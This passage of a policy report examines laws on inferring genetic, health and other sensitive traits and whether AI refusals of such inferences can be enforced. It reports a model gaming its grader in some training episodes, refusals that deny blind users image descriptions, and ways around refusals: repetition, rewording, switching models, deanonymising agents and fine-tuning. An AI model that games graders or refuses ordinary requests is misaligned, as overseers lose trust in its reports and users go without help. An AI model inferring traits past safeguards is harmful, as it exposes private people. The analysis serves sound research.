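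Insurers will also have less data to use in a model. The government's explanation of the bill lists requesting someone's full medical records as an example of indirect soliciting, because the records may mention genetic tests. An insurer now has to ask narrower questions or have the doctor remove protected information first.

### Extending the ban by regulation

The government can change what the law protects by regulation, without passing a new law. It can add kinds of information to the definition of protected genetic information or remove them, and it can do the same for the definition of genetic testing. For example, it could protect inferences drawn from preventive care or exempt cholesterol tests.

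Under the bill, such a regulation would override the definitions that Parliament had approved. The Australian Human Rights Commission objected that this could weaken the ban. It accepted that regulations could add new tests, but wanted Parliament to make any large change to the definitions. Scamps, an independent member of Parliament, announced two amendments in response to these concerns in a speech on the bill, *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)*. The association for Australian pension funds, however, welcomed the power to make such regulations as a way to keep up with medical technology.

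AI models improve faster than parliaments pass laws, and a government could respond to a new kind of inference by regulation within months. But a government friendlier to insurers could use the same power to remove polygenic scores from the definition. Parliament can cancel a regulation, but only if enough members object.

One person who wrote to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee wanted the law itself to also ban indirect uses of genetic information, such as risk scores or outside companies' analyses that rely heavily on it. The ban would cover a score calculated partly from DNA, but probably not a prediction based on purchases alone, because that would use no genetic data.

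The government must review the ban after five years. The Commission complained that the review does not have to consider whether the ban reduces discrimination. Tiller had asked that life insurers be required to collect data for the review. Without that data, the reviewers would struggle to tell whether insurers had replaced test results with inferences.

### Disability law

An inference that the ban doesn't cover may still be illegal. Australia's Disability Discrimination Act protects people from worse treatment because of a disability that they have, that they may develop (including because of their genes), or that someone else thinks they have. An employer who rejects an applicant because a chatbot suggested she will develop Huntington disease may therefore break the law even if the chatbot is wrong.

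Insurers are exempt if their discrimination is reasonable, given statistical data or other relevant factors. The 2026 law removes this exemption if they rely on protected genetic information. If they rely on a prediction based on purchases, they can still use the exemption, but they need evidence. A life insurer that charged more because of a chatbot's guess might have trouble showing that the guess was reasonable. An insurer with a carefully tested model would find this much easier, so disability law mainly protects applicants against bad predictions.

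### The United States, Canada and the UK

The American Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 defines genetic information to include the diseases of family members as well as genetic test results. Family history is the oldest way of inferring someone's genetic risk, and Australia's ban allows its use. Under the American law, an employer who used a model's estimate of a worker's risk of Huntington disease would be using genetic information if the estimate came from a parent's diagnosis, but probably not if it came from the worker's purchases.

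The act applies to health insurers and to employers with at least 15 workers, but not to life, disability or long-term care insurers. A separate law, the Affordable Care Act, forbids insurers to charge people more for individual health policies because of their health, however they learn about it. That ban covers predictions too, so the law doesn't need to define an inference.

American employers may not request genetic information, with some exceptions. Federal rules count an internet search as a request if it is likely to turn up genetic information about someone. An employer who asked an AI agent to find out what a worker's parents had died of would probably break this rule.

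Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 applies to almost anyone who offers goods, services or a contract, including insurers. They may not require someone to take a genetic test or disclose the result, and they need written consent to collect or use a result. The maximum penalty is a fine of C$1 million and five years in prison. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the act in 2020 by five votes to four. But the act defines a genetic test as an analysis of DNA, RNA or chromosomes, which is narrower than Australia's definition. Its penalties therefore don't cover inferences from other data, which may be why Canadian insurers have reportedly looked at medical care instead.

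The same Canadian law added "genetic characteristics" to the grounds of discrimination in the federal Human Rights Act. That phrase isn't limited to traits found by a test, so it could also cover inferred ones. However, the Human Rights Act mainly covers the federal government and industries such as banking and airlines, while the provinces regulate most insurance contracts.

The UK relies on an agreement between the government and the insurance industry. Insurers have agreed not to ask for predictive genetic test results, with a long-standing exception for Huntington disease when someone wants more than £500,000 of life insurance. They may ask about family history and symptoms. The agreement protects only certain kinds of test result, so it doesn't cover predictions made from someone's shopping or writing. But the two parties can revise it more easily than Parliament can change a statute,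 and the government has already acknowledged the problem of AI predictions.

### Sex and insurance in the European Union

A 2004 EU directive barred insurers from using sex, a trait almost every insurer knows, to set premiums, but let member states make exceptions where statistics supported the difference. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer group, challenged that provision, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down for new contracts from 21 December 2012, although nobody disputed that women live longer on average or that young men have more car accidents.

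In its guidelines on the ruling, the European Commission accepted that insurers could still use a factor that correlates with sex if it was a genuine risk factor in its own right. For example, a car insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even though more men drive powerful cars. It cannot charge more for a driver's height or weight, because these have little to do with accidents except that they suggest the driver's sex.

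This resembles Prince and Schwarcz's causal test and has the same weakness, since a powerful engine may both make accidents more likely and indicate that the driver is a man.

The economist Stephen McDonald compared British car insurance quotes from before and after the ban. He found signs that insurers had begun to rely more on young drivers' occupations, charging relatively more for jobs that men mostly do. This is what one would expect if insurers removed a variable from their models but kept its proxies, though the study covers only one market and insurers change their prices for many reasons.

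### When ordinary data become sensitive

European data protection law covers inferences much more directly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to certain kinds of data, such as data about health, genetics, ethnicity, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. To use such data, an organisation generally needs explicit consent or another justification from a short list. The regulation's preamble counts "disease risk" as health data, whatever its source. The regulation defines genetic data as resulting "in particular" from a biological sample, so data obtained without a sample may also qualify.

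The Court of Justice has steadily expanded what counts as sensitive data to include more data that reveal a sensitive trait only indirectly.

- In case C-184/20 (2022), Lithuania required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his interests, including his partner's name, for publication online. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. The Court held that the stricter rules apply to data from which a reader can deduce a sensitive trait.
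- In case C-252/21 (2023), Meta was collecting data about people's visits to other websites, some of which were about sensitive subjects. The Court held that the stricter rules can apply whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.
- In case C-21/23 (2024), a German pharmacist was selling non-prescription medicines through Amazon. An adviser to the Court thought the orders said too little about the buyers' health, since people also buy medicine for others. The Court disagreed and held that the orders were health data even though the buyer was only probably the patient.

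By this reasoning, Target's pregnancy score would be health data even if many of the women were not pregnant. Philosophers disagree about whether a false inference can violate someone's privacy, but EU law protects people whether the inference is true or false.

The rulings leave unclear whether ordinary purchases are themselves sensitive data. If an order for cough medicine is health data, an order for unscented lotion might be too, once a company knows how to use it to predict pregnancy. Nearly all data could then be sensitive, as Solove objects, and that is a practical problem for every European shop. A court could limit the category to data that reveal a sensitive trait to an ordinary reader, or to data a company analyses to infer one. The second limit would burden shops less, but under the Meta ruling the company's purpose is irrelevant.

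A draft of the European Commission's plans to simplify digital law, leaked in November 2025, would have limited the extra protection mostly to data that *directly* reveal a sensitive trait. That would have largely undone these rulings. The proposal that the Commission published on 19 November left this change out, but it included an exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system after the developer has tried to keep them out. If removing the data would take disproportionate effort, the developer would have to stop the model from revealing them or using them in its answers. This would be close to a legal duty to refuse, but it would cover only data already in the system, not every guess a model could make.

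### What the GDPR still permits

The GDPR doesn't forbid insurers from inferring applicants' health. An insurer can ask applicants to consent to an analysis of their purchases, and an applicant who needs life insurance for a mortgage may feel unable to say no. Consent has to be freely given, so a regulator could reject that applicant's consent as invalid, but someone would first have to complain or investigate.

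The rules are stricter when a computer makes the decision. In 2023 the Court held that SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a bank relies on heavily in deciding whether to lend. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. Automated decisions generally need explicit consent, a contract that makes them necessary, or a law that authorises them. The conditions are stricter still if the decisions use health data. A company that sold health scores to insurers could therefore not avoid responsibility by leaving the final decision to them.

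The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activities, so a father who asks a chatbot whether his daughter is pregnant is probably not breaking it. But it does apply to companies that provide the tools for those activities. The chatbot's developer may therefore need a legal basis for processing the daughter's data, and her father can't consent for her if she is an adult. This gives developers in Europe a reason to have their models refuse, although regulators would have to decide how far developers are responsible for what users ask.

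### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), argue that data protection law is weakest for inferences, which are the main use AI makes of personal data. People have fairly strong rights over data they hand over, such as the right to see and correct them, but much weaker rights over what a company infers from those data. A right to correct errors is also of little use against a prediction of future illness.

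Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right for what they call high-risk inferences. These are inferences that invade someone's privacy or damage their reputation, and that are hard to verify but matter to an important decision. Before using one, a company would have to explain:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is acceptable and relevant to the decision;
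3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards. Most of the models used to infer teenagers' wellbeing from their messages would fail the third test. A model that accurately predicted the risk of Huntington disease from cooking videos would pass it, but an insurer would still have to justify using the videos. The proposal therefore covers good guesses as well as bad ones, whereas OpenAI's rule against ungrounded inferences mainly covers bad ones.

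The second test will be the hardest to apply, because supporters of actuarial fairness and their critics disagree about what is relevant to a premium. The proposal mostly leaves regulators and courts to settle that disagreement. It also creates a lot of paperwork for companies that make thousands of inferences a day, although limiting the proposal to high-risk inferences would reduce it.

### American states that name inferences

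Some American states' privacy laws cover inferences. California's definition of personal information includes inferences a company draws to profile someone's characteristics, predispositions or behaviour. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask for their data are entitled to see these inferences, even if the company drew them from public records. The company does not have to reveal how its algorithm works. This helps people find out what a company has inferred about them, which is often the hardest step, but only if they ask.

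Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 goes further by protecting health information that a company works out from other data, expressly including "proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data". The state's attorney general has used Target's pregnancy score as an example of what the act covers. To make such a score today, a retailer would generally need the shopper's consent unless the score was necessary for something she had asked for. She could sue if the retailer scored her without the required consent.

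But the act exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers, including much of what insurers collect from their customers. It is therefore more likely to stop a retailer from making and selling a health score than to stop a life insurer from inferring one from its own application files.

Colorado's general privacy rules, separate from its insurance law, define "sensitive data inferences" about traits such as health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. A company normally needs consent to make these inferences. For people over 13, it can make them without consent if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person and the company deletes the inference within 24 hours, doesn't share it and uses it for nothing else. The exception suits a chatbot that infers from a user's question that they are probably diabetic, suggests a suitable recipe and then deletes the inference,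 but not one that stores it in memory for later conversations.

### The laws compared

| Law | Trait or information | Whom it binds | Does it cover an estimate made without a genetic test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's 2026 ban | Genetic tests and their results | Life insurers | Not if it comes from purchases or writing; unclear for preventive care |
| Australia's Disability Discrimination Act | Present, future or presumed disability | Employers, insurers and others | Yes, but insurers may use it if that is reasonable |
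| US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act | Genetic tests and family history | Health insurers and employers with at least 15 workers | Only if it comes from family history |
| Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act | Genetic test results | Almost anyone offering goods, services or contracts | No |
| UK agreement on genetic tests | Predictive genetic test results | Insurers that have signed up | No |
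| EU *Test-Achats* ruling | Sex | Insurers | Not about genes; it allows correlated factors that are genuine risks |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Health, genetics, ethnicity and other sensitive traits | Most organisations | Yes, but consent or another justification can permit it |
| California's privacy law | Personal characteristics in general | Larger businesses | Yes, and people can ask to see it |
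| Washington's My Health My Data Act | Health | Most businesses, with exemptions for some financial and medical data | Yes, usually requiring consent |
| Colorado's privacy rules | Health, ethnicity, religion and other sensitive traits | Larger companies, with exemptions | Yes, usually requiring consent |

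## Whether a refusal can be enforced

Laws and company policies can forbid a model from inferring someone's health or ethnicity, but a developer has to make the model comply, and somebody has to notice when it doesn't. How hard this is depends on what the rule is meant to prevent.

Suppose an employer asks a model to help staff a project, and the model can read messages suggesting that one employee is pregnant. Even if the model refuses to say that she is probably pregnant, it can still infer this and leave her off the project because of it, which may look like an ordinary staffing decision.

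### How often models refuse

Many models now decline direct questions about strangers. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, took 300 prompts from each of four existing tests of social bias. A typical prompt pairs a photograph with a question that can't be answered from it, such as whether the person is a CEO or a secretary. The table gives each model's lowest and highest refusal rates across the four tests.

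| Model | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 97% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 61% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 35% | 94% |

Anyone can download the weights of the last three models, so refusals are no longer confined to commercial chatbots. But a single refusal rate is a poor measure of how often a model refuses, because the same model can decline 97 per cent of one set of questions and 49 per cent of another.

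Refusal rates can also depend on who is in the picture. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) gave six models, most of them small, AI-generated pictures of people from five ethnic groups and collected 1,000 answers per group from each model. Qwen2-VL refused 51 per cent of requests about Asian people and 35 per cent of those about Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65 per cent of requests about Asian people and 49 per cent of those about Middle Eastern people. The other four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, refused at most 2.2 per cent of requests about any group. The differences between groups persisted with real photographs.

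The higher refusal rates are not clearly better. Six of the ten prompts asked only for a description, such as "Describe this person", and some of the refusals were blank replies. A blind user asking what a family photograph showed would often have got no description from these two models, and even more often if the family was Asian. Both models are old, so the size of the gap may be different in current ones.

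Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) found similar unevenness in text (*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*). They sent GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 thousands of hostile requests that differed only in the group they targeted. The models refused more often when the target was Jews, Muslims or Mexicans than when it was Taoists, Americans or French people. These were requests for abuse, not inference. But if refusals are uneven because developers train hardest on the groups attacked most often, a rule against inferring religion might also work less well for small religions.

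A model may follow such a rule for one trait and not for another. In tests by Panda and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B seldom guessed a writer's race or gender from a neutral question, but it guessed their education more than 95 per cent of the time. Adding an instruction to abstain removed most guesses without retraining, though it worked least well for education. A business that builds a model into its product could add such an instruction or leave it out.

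Whether a model refuses also depends on the wording of the request. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, showed AI-generated faces to image models from Google and OpenAI. Both models consistently refused to say whether a person was gay, and both refused more than 90 per cent of the time when asked which of two people was more likely to be gay. But when asked to alter a face to look "gay" or "straight" and to belong to a given ethnic group, Google's model complied with all but five of 8,016 requests, and OpenAI's complied with about 76 per cent within five attempts.

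A separate classifier could tell the "gay" versions from the "straight" ones 83 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This shows that a model can refuse to apply a stereotype to a photograph and still reproduce it in a drawing. The pictures may reflect nothing more than stereotypes, so the result doesn't show that either model can tell who is gay.

OpenAI's model sometimes refused a request and then complied with an identical one. Even when a model's average refusal rate is high, a user may therefore get an answer by repeating the request. If a model refuses 90 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks five times has a 41 per cent chance of getting an answer.

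A consistent rule can also fail if the model refuses only when it has found something. Suppose someone sends a photograph of a colleague and asks whether he looks ill. If the model says "no" when it sees no sign of illness and declines otherwise, anyone who gets a refusal can guess the reason. To prevent this, the model has to decline even when it could offer reassurance.

### When Claude named the author

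Identifying a writer from a text raises the same enforcement problem as inferring a trait. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 the first 125 words of an unpublished column and asked who had written it, and it named her. Piper's account in The Argument, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, reports that the model also identified her from a school progress report, a film review, part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. A friend who repeated the test on another computer got the same result.

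Claude could not name friends of Piper's who publish little under their own names. For one of them, it named two other members of the same online chat group. Its explanations were also poor. It justified one correct answer by claiming that effective altruists famously love the film Piper had reviewed, which she doubts. A model's stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of what it based an inference on, and an auditor could not rely on them to find out whether it had used a proxy.

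Other people's results were mixed. Some fairly obscure bloggers reported that Opus 4.7 named them reliably. Another writer had four successes and four failures, and thought the successes came more from subject matter than style.

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May. Users soon reported that it refused to identify authors far more often, and that when it did guess, it was usually wrong. Its behavior was inconsistent, however. One writer said that the model had named them from 500 words of a forthcoming post, but that with a later piece it guessed only after four rounds of persuasion, and the right name was not among its first 20.

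Anthropic may have trained the model to decline. That would explain the refusals and fit one user's impression that Claude's written reasoning sometimes came close to the right person before Claude answered that it had no idea. Such training explains the wrong guesses less well, unless the model was also withholding names it could have given.

Alternatively, the model may have lost some of the ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, its report on the model's tests, says the model outperformed Opus 4.7 on nearly all capability evaluations, which counts against a general decline. But a particular skill can get worse. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical reading of the card, notes that Opus 4.8 was worse at running a simulated shop, which Anthropic attributed to dropping some training in business skills.

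The same critique contains evidence for a third explanation, that Opus 4.8 is more cautious about people in general. On a standard test of social bias, Claude's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 88 to 81 to 72 per cent over recent versions. Almost all of Opus 4.8's wrong answers were "cannot be determined", even though the text stated the answer. A model with that habit might decline to name an author even without any specific training about authors.

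Anthropic's list of evaluations does not include author identification, so it does not settle whether Opus 4.8 can still identify authors. *Truesight*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests testing what a model can infer but won't say by making it choose from a fixed list of options, or by reading the probability it assigns to each. If Opus 4.8 had to choose among ten possible authors and was right far more than 10 per cent of the time, it would still have the ability. A score near 10 per cent would be harder to interpret, because a model trained to withhold names might also choose badly.

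Whatever caused the change, Claude's refusals to name writers in June no longer protected those writers by November. *Frontier models need only one text* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, was the best of the tested models at naming people, and that models rarely refuse this task when people use them through the programming interface. The models could name the reviewer for about half of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public.

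### Getting past a refusal

People can often overcome a refusal by persisting or rewording the request. A request can also look so ordinary that the model may not refuse it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built an agent that searches the web for the person behind an anonymous profile, for $1 to $4 per profile. They tested it on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their real identities, after removing the links and other direct identifiers. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly.

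These users were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. Using interviews with 33 scientists, the agent named nine correctly, as far as the researchers could judge, and two wrongly. It refused or gave no name for the other 22.

Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers can block this kind of work, because it consists largely of summarising, searching and ranking, which are common uses of models. Attribute inference is hard to block for the same reason. An insurer could have a model summarise each applicant's shopping habits and then apply its own formula to the summaries to predict diabetes, without ever asking the model about the disease.

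### Estimates that shape an answer unseen

A model that never states an estimate may still use one. To test for this, Hirota and colleagues attached a photograph to an unrelated request. They told the model that the photograph showed the user, then asked for, say, a story about an imaginary person. None of the models in their refusal test declined.

The photograph still affected the stories. Male users got more mechanics as characters, and female users got more nurses. Black users got more health workers, and white users got more lawyers. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 means the user's group made no difference, GPT-5 scored 14.5 for gender and 16.8 for race. Across gender and race, the four commercial models averaged 19 and the 16 open models averaged 29. GPT-5 had refused between half and nearly all of the direct questions about strangers in photographs, but its stories still varied with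 the user's appearance.

The scores probably overstate the effect somewhat, because they can't fall below zero and chance differences between groups push them up. But chance probably wouldn't produce such familiar stereotypes. The effect also depends on how much freedom the task allows. On multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-5's accuracy hardly varied with the user's photograph, and its scores were 0.5 for gender and 0.4 for race. Insurers and employers may ask for something in between, such as a written assessment of an applicant, which leaves more room for bias than an exam does.

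Panda and colleagues found a smaller effect with text alone. They had models guess the gender of the person asking a neutral question, then compared each model's ordinary answer with the answers it gave when told that the user was a man or a woman. The ordinary answer was slightly closer to the one for the guessed gender. When the GPT-4.1 model they tested guessed "male", for instance, its ordinary answer was an average distance of 0.93 from the answer for men and 0.96 from the answer for women.

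This test works only if the model states a guess, so it can't be used on a model that always declines, and GPT-5 nearly always declined. Hirota and colleagues designed their own method because refusals had made older bias tests unreliable. A refusal can therefore make an unspoken inference harder to detect without removing its effects.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look directly for an inference that a model hasn't stated. As a model processes a conversation, it calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, which it uses to choose its next words. To test whether the activations contain an estimate that the user is pregnant, researchers would collect conversations with users known to be pregnant and users known not to be, record the activations, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also works on new users, the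 activations contain information about whether a user is pregnant.

Detecting an estimate of pregnancy in a model's activations with a probe doesn't prove that the model uses it. A stronger test is to alter the activations along the direction the probe associates with pregnancy. If the model removes wine from a dinner plan when researchers push the activations toward pregnancy and restores it when they push them the other way, the estimate is affecting the answer.

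Anthropic has used related methods to study whether Opus 4.8 considers how its work will be graded. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* reports that in about 0.1 per cent of training episodes, the model wrote about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Using a tool that translates activations into text, Anthropic found signs of trying to exploit the grader in about 0.5 per cent of sampled episodes, though that figure includes some cases it considers harmless. This suggests that written reasoning can leave out a good deal. A developer who checked only a model's written reasoning for health inferences could similarly miss some.

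These methods can also mislead. When Anthropic suppressed the activations linked to the model's awareness of being tested, the model's output mentioned tests less often. But one of the meaningless changes it made for comparison had about the same effect. Altering activations can change a model's output for reasons unrelated to the concept under study, so a single experiment with the wine would not be enough.

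Normally only the developer can run such checks on a commercial model, because outsiders can't see its activations. A regulator would need access to the model or have to trust the developer's report.

Removing the information a model needs to make the estimate could be dangerous as well as hard. A model that can't infer that a user is probably pregnant can't warn her about a medicine that harms a fetus.

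It is more practical to check what the model does than what goes on inside it. The employer in the staffing example could submit the same request with and without the messages that hint at pregnancy, and see whether the model recommends the woman both times. Repeating this for many employees would show whether such hints make people less likely to be recommended for projects. The employer could also withhold the messages from the model, since they aren't needed to staff a project.

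### Predictors that never refuse

Refusals are harder to enforce once a model's weights are public, because anyone with the weights can train the model further. Liao and colleagues showed that a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour. They trained three open models on 100 examples of negative answers about a company and 100 ordinary examples on other subjects. The average share of negative answers about the company rose from 7 to 85 per cent in one model, from 5 to 71 in another and from 6 to 56 in the third. The study implanted opinions and did not try to remove refusals, but refusals are also learned through training, so people with the weights can probably train them away too.

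An open model doesn't have to be the newest to infer personal traits. Researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to infer the country and gender of ChatGPT users from their conversations, and anyone can run that model without a developer seeing the requests.

Many prediction programs take in data and return a number, so they have no refusals to remove. Target's pregnancy score was a statistical formula, and the method Colorado wanted insurers to use to estimate race needs only names and addresses. A large insurer's model may also predict illness better than a general-purpose chatbot, because the insurer can train it on years of its own customers' claims, which the chatbot lacks.

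### Comparing the levers

Developers, regulators and the websites that hold people's data have ways to limit inference other than model refusals. These methods differ in whom they can restrict and in how anyone would discover a breach.

| Lever | Whom it can reach | Whom it misses | Evidence that a breach leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse | Everyone who uses that model | Anyone with another model or a purpose-built predictor | The answer, if the user keeps it |
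| A developer's usage policy | Customers who could lose their access | People who run their own models | Little, unless the developer keeps logs |
| Logging and monitoring | Users of models that the developer runs | People who run their own models or whose requests look ordinary | A record of the request, linked to an account |
| Limits on bulk access to data | Anyone who collects profiles from a website, with any model | Organisations that already hold the data | Unusual download traffic |
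| Audits of decisions | Insurers, lenders and employers, whatever system they use | Private individuals | Prices or hiring rates that vary with a proxy |
| Duties on businesses that deploy a model | Companies that use a model in a product or a decision | Individuals, and staff who use private accounts | Missing or false records of tests |
| Penalties and lawsuits | Anyone within a court's reach | Anyone who isn't caught | None; they rely on evidence from the other levers |

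Of the measures in the table, only training a model to refuse can stop a curious father before he gets an answer, but it also leaves the least evidence when it fails. If he uses a model to infer that his daughter is probably pregnant, she may never find out that he asked.

Logging solves part of that problem, but it creates a new collection of sensitive data. To catch people who misuse health inferences, a developer has to record who asked about whose health, including the many people who asked about themselves. A developer could reduce the risk by quickly deleting most requests and keeping only those that suggest large-scale profiling, such as an account submitting 4,000 named shoppers in an afternoon. Such activity is easier to spot than a single question about a daughter, which looks like thousands of other requests.

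Audits, by contrast, can't reach the father, but they can reach an insurer that uses its own model, because an auditor examines the prices and doesn't need to know which software produced them. Audits also provide the best evidence that a model acted on an estimate it never stated. But an insurer can often give another reason for a price, and the auditor then has to show that this reason doesn't account for the difference in prices.

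Duties on businesses can make enforcement easier. If the law requires an insurer to record which data it gave a model and how it tested the results, a regulator can penalise missing records without first proving that the model inferred anyone's health. The insurer then has a reason to run the tests.

How well a penalty deters depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a forbidden estimate would save an insurer A$500,000, and the only risk is a single fine of A$1.65 million, the top penalty reported for Australia's ban on genetic discrimination. The insurer would still profit, on average, unless the chance of being caught was above 30 per cent. A regulator could raise the fine, but better records might be a stronger deterrent when inferences leave little trace.

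### Whether friction is enough

Supporters of refusal can accept that a determined person will get an estimate and still think refusal worthwhile, because much snooping is casual. A jealous partner may type a question on impulse and drop it when the model declines. Similarly, an official who comes across an anonymous pamphlet criticising the government may not try another chatbot if the first refuses to name the author.

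A guess that someone has to coax out of a model is also less useful. A person who persuades a model to explain how to repair an engine can test the instructions. The official can't easily check who wrote a pamphlet, and the persuasion itself may have pushed the model towards a particular sort of person. That may discourage a careful official, but a careless one will believe the answer. When Claude misidentified Piper's friend, it named real members of the same group, and people like them might suffer if an official believed such a mistake.

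Friction is weaker when people can easily switch models. In the tests by Liao and colleagues, someone who met a refusal from Phi-3.5-Vision and picked another of the six models at random had a four in five chance of getting one that answered nearly everything. One model's refusal therefore protects people mainly if most snoopers use that model, or if the other popular models refuse too. Agents reduce friction further, since a program that spends a few dollars searching for a person doesn't stop after one refusal.

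The argument for friction depends on how many people give up after a refusal, but the studies of refusal measure only how often models decline. A developer could estimate how many give up from its own logs by checking how often users who were refused an inference about someone else asked again within a day. It could also compare users who received a flat refusal with users who were offered an alternative, such as advice on how to raise a worry with the person concerned. Users who get that advice may be less likely to try another chatbot.
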